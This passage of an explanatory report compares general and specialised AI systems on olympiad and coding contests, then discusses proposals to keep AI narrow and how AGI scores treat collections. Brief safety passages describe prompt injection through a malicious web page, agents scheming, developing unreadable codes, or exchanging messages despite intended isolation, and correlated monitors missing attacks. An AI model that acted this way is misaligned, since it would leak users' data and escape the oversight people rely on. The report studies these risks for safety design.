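That time excludes translating the problems into formal language, which people did beforehand by hand for all of them and which takes some mathematical judgement. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. If a translator accidentally added a condition, the system might have an easier theorem to prove. The other problems took up to three days, far longer than students get.

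The 2024 result gives the strong claim some support, because two systems that exchanged nothing during the contest earned more points together than either could alone. But people translated the problems into formal language for both systems, and a general model had helped to produce AlphaProof's training data.

### General models in 2025 and 2026

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) say the model worked in ordinary language from the official problems and finished within the students' time limit. It needed no translators and no separate system for geometry. The IMO's graders marked the answers but didn't examine the model or how Google ran it.

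Google had prepared this model for the contest by giving it extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some general hints about IMO questions. It was general in the sense that one system handled every type of problem, but we can't tell how well it would have done without the preparation.

OpenAI also reported 35 points, from an experimental general-purpose reasoning model. The company hadn't entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says former IMO medallists marked the model's proofs.

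In 2026, two Chinese companies, Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) and Huawei, announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Xiaohongshu used a language model called dots-note-3.0, which Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes as the lightest of a family of three. Huawei used a system called Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said the organisers graded its answers and allowed no human help, and Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) reports that both companies' answers were officially graded.

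These scores show what AI can do more clearly than they show whether general ability produced the results. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that the companies hadn't published enough about model size, computing power or number of attempts to allow an independent comparison. Either system might have had extensive olympiad training.

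Nvidia's Nemotron is better documented. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how researchers trained this general model for olympiad mathematics and entered it officially. IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran his own test on the 2026 problems and reported that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math each scored 42 points. According to Jurnalul, agents built on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers, so these scores are weaker evidence than official ones.

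### The formal provers also improved

Comparing the general models of 2026 with the specialised provers of 2024 would be unfair. In 2025, the start-up Harmonic published formal proofs of five of the six IMO problems, as many as Google's and OpenAI's general models solved. ByteDance's prover solved four. But people still had to write the questions in a form the provers could handle, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

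| Year | System | Type | IMO result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Two specialists | 28 points | Two mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General model with extra maths training | 35 points | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's model | General model | 35 points | Former medallists |
| 2025 | Harmonic's prover | Formal prover | 5 of 6 problems | Lean |
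| 2025 | ByteDance's prover | Formal prover | 4 of 6 problems | Lean |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 points | IMO graders, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia | Undisclosed design | 42 points | IMO graders, according to Jurnalul |
| 2026 | Nemotron | General model with extra maths training | 30 points | IMO graders |
| 2026 | Axiom Math's system | Formal prover | 42 points | AI agents, in an investor's test |

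Axiom Math's AxiomProver also attempted the 2025 Putnam, a very hard mathematics examination for university students. It solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Researchers can now give it a problem in ordinary language and it translates the problem into Lean itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

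The provers have therefore kept up quite well by becoming broader. One Putnam problem involved the centre of a circle through three points. Axiom's commentary, quoted by Zhao (2026) in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, concludes that a separate geometry engine is "not a must-have". Provers that specialise in mathematics still work, but they no longer seem to need a separate system for geometry.

General models can now do the formal work too. *MechGeo* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to help translate the 2026 geometry problem into Lean, and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove it. The proof was 569 lines long and took about 82 minutes. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a different problem in 19 seconds, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests a dedicated engine can still be much faster.

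### A tailored model against its successor

Programming contests allow a closer comparison, because OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports tests of three systems, one tailored to a single contest and the others general.

- **o1** was a general reasoning model.
- **o1-ioi** was o1 with extra training on programming problems and a procedure that engineers designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They split each problem into its scored parts and generated 10,000 programs for each part. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.
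- **o3** was a later general model, with more training and no procedure designed for programming. For each IOI problem it produced 1,024 programs, and the researchers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing.

The systems also faced simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that rates competitive programmers.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
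| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold at the IOI was about 360 points. The tailored system passed it only when the researchers raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, while o3 passed it under the normal limit.

Part of o3's advantage came from methods it learned in training. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its results with those of its faster one. This check serves some of the same purpose as the engineers' test inputs, which fits Ngo's argument, in his discussion of Drexler's services, that training finds better methods than people design.

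But tailoring had clearly helped o1, raising its CodeForces rating by 541 points, slightly more than the 510 points by which o3 beat the full o1-ioi system. OpenAI also gave o3 more training and ran it on the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. The comparison shows that a newer general model beat an older tailored one, but not how a tailored o3 would have done.

### Tailoring a newer model

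Nvidia researchers have since tried something close to that. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained two general Nemotron models on solutions to programming contest problems. Their table of single attempts includes general models from other developers. These are the shares of the available IOI points, and of the problems at a university contest called the ICPC, that each model earned on average:

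| Model | Preparation | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | General | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Several domains | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| Nano-CC | Programming contests | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | General | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Ultra-CC | Programming contests | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 56.8% | 69.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Both specialised models beat the general models they came from, the small one by a wide margin and the large one by a narrower margin, but they lost to the best general models. They had also been trained on solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A version of Ultra-CC trained on GLM-5.2's solutions reached 59.4% at the IOI, which was still lower than GLM-5.2's own score.

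Repeated attempts with feedback changed the results. For the 2026 IOI, the researchers adapted Ultra-CC and its harness to the contest and scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top student. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. The researchers kept to the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but used up to 760 advanced graphics chips.

Their standard procedure for programming contests, without the final adaptations, later averaged 521.72 on the same problems. Its five runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the 2026 adaptations may have added nothing. But even the standard procedure uses a specialised model, and these results don't show what GLM-5.2 would have scored with the same harness.

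With good software around it, a general model can reach a gold-medal score without retraining. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, did this on the 2025 IOI problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike and chose which ones to submit. A good deal of the contest strategy was therefore in the software around the model.

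### What helps a general model catch up

General models gain most where tasks share methods. Proofs in number theory and geometry both involve choosing a useful object to introduce and checking that each step follows, so practice in one should help with the other. Mathematics and programming may overlap similarly.

The evidence suggests transfer, but its effect is hard to separate from that of more training. OpenAI's reasoning models improved at repairing real software as well as at contests, and o3 scored 22.8 points above o1 on one software-repair test. The researchers used no special procedure for that test, but o3 was trained much more than o1, and its training could have included similar work. Nemotron-Cascade 2 shows at least that one small model can cover several domains. Given many attempts, it reached gold-medal scores at both the IOI and the ICPC in 2025, according to *Nemotron-Cascade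 2* (2026). On single attempts, it did worse than Nano-CC, a model of the same size trained only on contests.

Ordinary mathematical writing is far more plentiful than Lean proofs, which favours models that learn from text. Formal provers can make up some of the difference by training on millions of problems, because Lean checks their proofs automatically.

Specialised models may stay in use even after general models match them, because they can cost less to run. Nano-CC did slightly better than Nemotron Ultra on the 2025 IOI with 3 billion active parameters, while Nemotron Ultra has 55 billion, about 18 times as many. But Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

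### Chess, weather and calling a specialist

Chess and weather forecasting seem to favour specialised systems more than mathematics competitions do. A dedicated chess engine such as Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, and training a language model on more text would not give it that speed. AlphaZero's history suggests that a learning method can move between fields more easily than a trained system can. The same method worked for chess and for Lean proofs, but developers had to train it again for the proofs.

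Weather models learn from decades of temperature, wind and pressure measurements, most of which never appear in ordinary text. When Google DeepMind introduced its weather model GraphCast in 2023, it compared the forecasts with those of a physics-based simulation. That is a demanding comparison, but it doesn't show how a general model would do with the same data. We can't infer this from the olympiad results either, because people write mathematical arguments in words, whereas most weather data is never put into text.

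A general model may not need to match a specialist if it can use one, like the chatbot that uses Stockfish to choose its chess moves. For a user who wants both chess and conversation, the pair is as useful as a single system that does both, as long as part of the system detects when to call the engine.

Mathematicians have used a similar division of labour. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Harmonic's specialised prover, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. The problems were fairly easy by research standards, and one matched a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much broader set of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of proofs.

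Passing work to a formal checker can introduce errors. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons in ordinary language and then proves the result in Lean. For the 2026 IMO problems, its developers added a final judge that compares the original problem and the informal argument with the Lean version, and rejects the solution if the formal proof leaves out something important. In 2024, human translators had to make sure the Lean version matched the original problem before AlphaProof could start.

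## Proposals to keep AI systems narrow and separate

A mathematician who sends a general model's proof to a formal prover wants the two systems to work closely together. Some writers on AI safety worry about where such integration leads, and would limit how much any one system can do. The three main proposals differ in what they keep separate, and none would put systems in silos.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

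In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties in one system: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope, including the ability to take on new tasks) and intelligence (competence at mental work). AlphaFold has only intelligence, because it predicts protein structures extremely well but does nothing else and takes no actions. A self-driving car is autonomous but does one job. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as general but weak in autonomy and intelligence.

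In 2025, he thought only people had all three at a high level. A system that lacks any of the three still needs people to choose its tasks, carry out its advice or do the hard parts. A system with all three could replace them, and he doubts that anyone could control such a system if it were much more capable than people.

Aguirre's alternative is "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems and general models of roughly human ability, as long as people keep control. He would combine these tools into larger systems that could be highly general and capable even though no part came close to AGI. People would have to be able to understand what the parts passed to one another. He cites Drexler's model of bounded services as a precedent. His proposal therefore relies on the weak claim, since it needs connected tools to supply most of what people want from AGI.

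He thinks we would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. For example, nuclear physics already has physicists, and better tools would help them. He accepts that some cures would come later and that this would be a real loss, but argues that we could still build AGI once we knew how to do it safely. Clinical trials cause much of the delay in drug development, which gives his argument some support. But he doesn't quantify the loss, and people who die waiting for a cure wouldn't benefit later.

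### Computing caps, liability and licences

Aguirre would require developers to report how much computing they use, and would cap it. The caps would start at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for all the computing that goes into an AI output, including training, and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for running a system.

The total would include the training of every model that contributed to the output, so connected specialists would count together. But specialists can be small. Aguirre puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and AlphaFold's at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a hundred-thousandth as much. Five million systems of AlphaFold's size could contribute to one output before their combined training reached the cap. The caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence and would do little to stop a patchwork of small systems from becoming general.

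Caps on computing would also weaken with time. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, three years of progress would let a developer do almost 16 times as much within the same cap, so governments would have to keep lowering it.

For AGI itself, he relies more on liability and licences. Developers of a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe, or that it used little computing. The licensing rules would get stricter with each property:

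| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Safety case with guarantees, including a permanent off switch |
| Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

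These rules depend on what counts as one system. If an orchestrator uses a hundred narrow agents, each agent might qualify for the lighter rules even though the network is strong in all three properties. The computing caps address this by counting all the computation that goes into an output. It is less clear how a court would apply the liability rule, particularly if the agents belonged to different companies.

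### Agents with deliberate limits

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes dividing work among agents that developers have deliberately limited. It sets out an argument and a research programme rather than experimental results.

Under one proposal, separate agents would plan, write code, look up information and check the results, with each agent capable mainly in its speciality. The reason given is that making one large model more capable can improve its reasoning and coding, but also its ability to manipulate people or scheme against them.

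Each task requires certain abilities at certain levels, and too much of some abilities makes harm possible. A general model needs enough ability for every task, which is more than most single tasks require. A group of specialists can include just the agents that a particular task needs. For example, the kitchenware firm doesn't need an agent that can negotiate with suppliers when it translates customer surveys.

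Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that several limited abilities might together be enough to cause harm. This is a serious problem, because connecting agents pools their abilities for harmful as well as useful work. Limits on abilities help most when the harmful job needs a combination of abilities that the useful job doesn't.

Developers could limit the data an agent can access, the tools it can use, its memory, how far ahead it plans and the goals it pursues. Hyland and colleagues particularly warn against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication. A malicious web page could trick such an agent into sending the private data to a stranger. A firm could instead give customer records to one agent, web reviews to another and email to a third. This separation would help only if something checked what the agents passed to one another,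 since they could otherwise leak the records together.

They would also separate planning from execution and proposing from approving, much as many offices don't let the person who requests a payment approve it.

Restricting an agent's permissions is easier than restricting its abilities. An agent built on a general model keeps the model's knowledge after a developer removes its tools. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether to build limited agents from scratch or to constrain general ones. They also don't know whether an agent with one limit, such as a short planning horizon, would compensate in other ways.

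### Experts with their own training data

Belova and colleagues argue for separation mainly on grounds of cost and energy. Their March 2026 proposal builds on the general argument that small models are cheaper to run, and adds a method for training specialists. Developers would collect good textbooks, papers and internal documents from one field and extract a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug acts on which protein. A program would follow chains of these facts to generate questions with worked answers, which would be used to train a small model.

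They report that a 32-billion-parameter medical model, trained on about 24,000 such questions, outperformed larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions. A 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest medical reasoning tasks. These are good results for small models, but medical knowledge is unusually well organised, and both general models now have stronger successors.

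The energy figures are harder to interpret. An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop answered a short prompt in 0.4 seconds at about 7 watts, using roughly 3 joules, or 0.001 watt-hours. A long query to the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model used an estimated 29 watt-hours. Belova and colleagues warn against turning these numbers into a ratio, because the second task was far larger. Running the same DeepSeek-R1 query on Microsoft's Azure servers took about 7 watt-hours, so the infrastructure alone made a fourfold difference. Belova and colleagues also expect cheaper AI to increase demand, which would offset some of the savings.

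They propose choosing the model *M* that maximises

*P*(*M*) / (*E*(*M*) + *λC*(*M*))

where *P* is performance in the field, *E* is energy use, *C* is cost and *λ* sets how much cost matters. If a specialist scores 90 with a denominator of 1, its value is 90. A general model that scores 95 with a denominator of 10 gets only 9.5. But a poor model that scores 30 with a denominator of 0.1 gets 300, so the formula needs a minimum score. Belova and colleagues do say elsewhere that a specialist should reach expert level.

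The training data would also be only partly separate. The proposal is to start from general models such as Llama or Phi, which were trained on many subjects together, and then give each copy its own specialist training.

The three proposals therefore separate different things:

| | Training data | Abilities | Permissions | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | May be shared | Strict rules for systems strong in all three properties | People keep the important decisions | Allowed if people can follow it |
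| Hyland and colleagues | Can be separate for each agent | Limited mainly to a speciality | Separate for each agent | Allowed but monitored |
| Belova and colleagues | Separate after general training | Deep in one field | People approve irreversible actions | Required |

### Pressure to connect

Companies have strong reasons to remove these separations. Ngo doubts that firms would keep people in charge of strategy, and the same doubt applies to keeping AI systems separate. Hyland and colleagues agree that AI companies have strong incentives to build one product for many uses.

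Low prices encourage firms to buy specialist AI systems but don't keep those systems separate. A firm with three cheap specialist systems can save even more by letting them exchange results without an employee in between.

Under Aguirre's proposals, strict liability would make the riskiest systems expensive, and the computing caps would make collections of smaller tools more attractive. Because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, he thinks governments could enforce the caps through them. But China and the United States would each have to decide against building superintelligence, and then agree on how to verify each other's compliance. Hyland and colleagues hope that the EU's AI Act will help, because its heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models. Without rules like these, developers facing much competition would probably not keep their systems separate.

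### Problems that cross fields

Belova and colleagues use diabetic kidney disease as one example of why expert models must communicate. A pharmacology model may need the diagnosis and a kidney assessment from other models before it can check whether a drug is safe. Their orchestrator therefore also decides the order in which to query the experts, and a later stage checks whether the answers agree.

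Hyland and colleagues accept that open-ended research and strategic planning may be hard to divide, and would give such work to people or more general agents. They also recognize that an orchestrator with unlimited information and authority would recreate the single powerful system they want to avoid. They suggest giving each orchestrator a narrow job, having several orchestrators check one another, and referring dangerous decisions to people.

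These limits make the orchestrator safer but less useful. An orchestrator that only assigns listed tasks would miss the kitchenware firm's labelling rule, and one broad enough to identify the rule would have much of the generality that the limits were meant to remove. People can handle what the orchestrator misses, but this causes delays that put a firm at a competitive disadvantage.

Even a single narrow task can require broad knowledge. Aguirre points out that self-driving cars have been difficult to develop because driving safely takes a wide understanding of the world.

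### Misuse of narrow tools

Narrow AI systems can also be dangerous. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. He also worries that powerful tools could give one malicious person help that once required hiring a team of specialists. Users can often remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download, so he would restrict what developers release.

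Keeping systems separate can make misuse harder to detect. Suppose a fraudster asks one tool to write a letter from a bank, another to design the letterhead and a third to find the addresses of elderly people. Each request could be innocent, and no tool receives all three. A single system given the whole plan would be more likely to refuse. This is one of the better safety arguments for integration, although it works only if the system is inclined to refuse harmful requests. Hyland and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on the general problem by Erik Jones and colleagues, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

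### Limited parts that interact badly

Harm can also arise when nobody intends it. Hyland and colleagues, citing Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), accept that large groups of simple agents can be hard to predict and that feedback between agents can amplify risks.

Even very simple narrow systems can affect each other through public information. Suppose two shops each use a program that reads the other's public price and sets its own 5% lower. After ten changes in total, the price has fallen by about 40%, although both programs work as designed and neither has sent the other a message.

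Hyland and colleagues reply that people have long experience of regulating markets and organisations, and that messages between agents are easier to inspect than the numbers inside a large model. Easier inspection is an advantage if the agents write in plain language, but agents under pressure to keep messages short might develop codes that people can't read. Hyland and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem.

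Testing each agent alone isn't enough either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines an agent as "safe in isolation" if, when it runs alone, it never requests a program from a forbidden set, whatever input it receives. An agent could pass this test because it makes such a request only after receiving two messages in a particular order, and nobody sends the second message when it runs alone. Another agent that only sends messages would also pass, but if the two ran together, the second agent could send the missing message and trigger a forbidden request.

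### Checking that agents are isolated

Developers who rely on isolation have to verify it. METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate in a July evaluation had exchanged messages, though these were general agents, not narrow systems.

Aguirre describes a possible safeguard in which each AI chip would connect only to chips on an approved list. This could limit the size of a cluster, but it wouldn't stop one system from reading what another had published, as the pricing programs do.

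A shared model is also a problem when developers use several agents as independent checks. If three monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are independent, an attack will get past all three one time in a thousand. If the monitors are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, it will get past all three one time in ten.

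## Capability scores and what they count as one system

Aguirre's liability rules depend on what counts as one system, and so does any score meant to show how close AI is to AGI. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems against skilled people. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, averages a system's scores in ten domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives lower scores to systems whose abilities are uneven. All three schemes seem meant for single systems, but testers could apply each one to a collection, with rather different results.

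### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues classify systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For written English, the comparison group includes only literate, fluent adults. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
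| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

A general system must handle a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills, and its level is the one it reaches on most of them. In a 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and similar chatbots at level 1. The chatbots had reached a higher level, Competent, on short essays and simple code, but not on most other tasks. The paper's September 2025 revision still lists every level of general AI above level 1 as "not yet achieved", but its examples date from 2023, so it is a poor guide to how today's models would rank.

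The comparison with skilled adults favours collections. A good accountant may be better than most accountants, but she probably can't write software or translate Finnish, and on a long list of tasks she would usually fall well below the median skilled adult. Few people, perhaps none, would count as Competent across the whole list, but a collection with one decent specialist for each task would. Whether the specialists were connected wouldn't matter in itself, because Morris and colleagues classify systems by what they can do, not how they do it.

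The requirement to learn new skills is harder for a collection of narrow systems to meet. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks to any AGI benchmark, and a system fails if it can't adequately do tasks that people typically can. Applying the kitchenware firm's labelling rule could be one of these tasks. If no specialist system can do it, the collection fails until a developer builds one that can.

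Morris and colleagues don't set a pass mark, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. These gaps matter more for a collection of narrow systems than for a single model, because whoever adds the tasks can favour ones for which a specialist system already exists.

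The scheme also has no category between narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. A growing collection of narrow systems could then move up the scale gradually, but it could do so just by adding more separate systems.

### Ten domains and an average

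Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult, and explicitly not with "a superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten that don't require a body. Each counts for a tenth of the total:

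AGI score = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub>) / 10

where each *s* is a score from 0 to 100 in one domain. The table gives the points that two models earned, out of a possible 10 in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
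| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The test is a set of task descriptions with examples, which anyone can use to grade a system by hand. For example, to test reasoning, the grader asks whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can of crisps knows that the crisps inside are mouldy. To test memory, the grader asks the system to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day.

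No 2026 model seems to have a full set of scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the original table. Recent progress in reasoning could change the total less than one might expect. If GPT-5 had got full marks for on-the-spot reasoning, with its other scores unchanged, its total would have risen only to 60%. A model that could remember new information from one day to the next might gain up to ten points.

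Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that often misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool, and a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work. They think such workarounds hide weaknesses and make a system look more general than it is. A collection of specialists depends on workarounds like these, since each member does what the others can't.

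However, they suggest that a future model might get its long-term memory from an added module. It isn't obvious why a memory module should count as part of the system when a search tool doesn't. A reasonable answer is that the module would learn from everything the model did and affect all its later work, while the search tool only fetches facts when asked.

Averaging the domains causes a separate problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed would still earn it 9 points out of 100, and he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

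### Lower scores for uneven systems

Fourati keeps the ten domains but changes how to combine them. He uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness:

AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores more. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

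To avoid choosing one value of *p*, Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

AGI<sub>AUC</sub> = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> AGI<sub>*p*</sub> d*p*

Measured by area under the curve (AUC), GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%. The 58% is an earlier total, one point above the sum in the table.

These lower figures depend heavily on how zero scores are handled. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but replacing zeros with a hundredth would have given it about 39. It is hard to say which replacement is better, because a test with a few questions can't distinguish an ability of one in a hundred from one in a million.

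The result also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati shows that the score drops to 19% as a weighted geometric mean of that ability's five parts, because GPT-5 scored zero on one of them. Finer divisions usually produce more zeros and a lower score.

Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, where Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scored 67%. Those benchmarks leave out lasting memory, where GPT-5 scored zero, so the results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as general as GPT-5. He warns that a score can only describe the abilities the tests cover.

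### Ten specialists with perfect scores

Suppose ten specialist systems each score 100 in a different one of the ten domains and 0 in the other nine. Each has an average of 10, a geometric mean of 0 and a score of about 1 on Fourati's measure. If a tester treats all ten as one system and takes the best score in each domain, the pool scores 100 on all three measures, even though no specialist has improved and the specialists have exchanged nothing.

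Neither an average nor a measure that penalises unevenness can therefore show whether the systems in a collection are connected. Fourati wants general intelligence to reason, learn and plan "as a unified system", but his formula only measures whether the scores are balanced. Balanced scores may be decent evidence that a single model's abilities work together, but they aren't evidence of this for a pool, because the tester balanced the scores by choosing which specialists to include.

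Testers could check directly whether the specialists are connected by adding items that need two domains at once. For example, a tester might play a voice and ask whether the same person spoke yesterday. The hearing specialist can analyse the voice but has no record of yesterday, and the memory specialist can't tell one voice from another. Ten domains make 45 pairs, so with one item for each pair, isolated specialists would fail all 45 items.

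How much this lowers the score depends on the weight of the new items:

| What the tester scores | Average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 10 | 0 | about 1 |
| Pool, ten domains | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pool, with all the pairs as an eleventh domain | 91 | 0 | about 39 |
| Pool, with each pair weighted like a domain | 18 | 0 | about 3 |

The geometric means in the table leave zeros as zeros, while the last column uses Fourati's replacement for them. His measure changes much more than the average does when the pairs form an eleventh domain, so it can detect missing connections well, but only if the tests include items that need those connections.

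Real specialists would probably get a few paired items right, because half the information is sometimes enough for a good guess. The actual test also already contains some combined items. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory, and one of their questions asks who took credit for an event in the film *Wicked*. A pool of silos would therefore score below 100 on their test, but testers couldn't tell from the total how much of the loss came from missing connections and how much from weak abilities. To measure that, they could run the same collection with and without its links and compare the results on the combined items.

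Taking the best score in each domain also assumes that something always picks the right specialist. In this example, the tester picks it, but software may choose badly, as it did in the pools of models that Marjanović and colleagues tested.

### Many attempts at one puzzle

The ARC-AGI tests show how much these choices matter. The organisation ARC Prize runs them to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. In one puzzle, a person might see spaceships with coloured particles inside and notice that the change moves the particles to each ship's nose.

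ARC Prize describes the puzzles as solvable by people and gives a human score of 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, this means that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. Its author knows of no one who has solved all 120 puzzles in the set that ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. The 100% is therefore a pooled score for people who worked separately, much like the pooled score of the ten specialists, and a single model that scores below it is not necessarily less able than a typical person.

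*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a three-stage system that Land built in December 2025 from general models (GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3).

1. The models produce up to 29 separate answers to a puzzle. Some reason about the grids as text, some as images, and some write code. If the early answers agree strongly, the system stops there to save money.
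2. Three judges, which are also language models, each read all the answers together with the reasoning behind them. Each judge picks a first and a second choice, and can also combine ideas from several answers.
3. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

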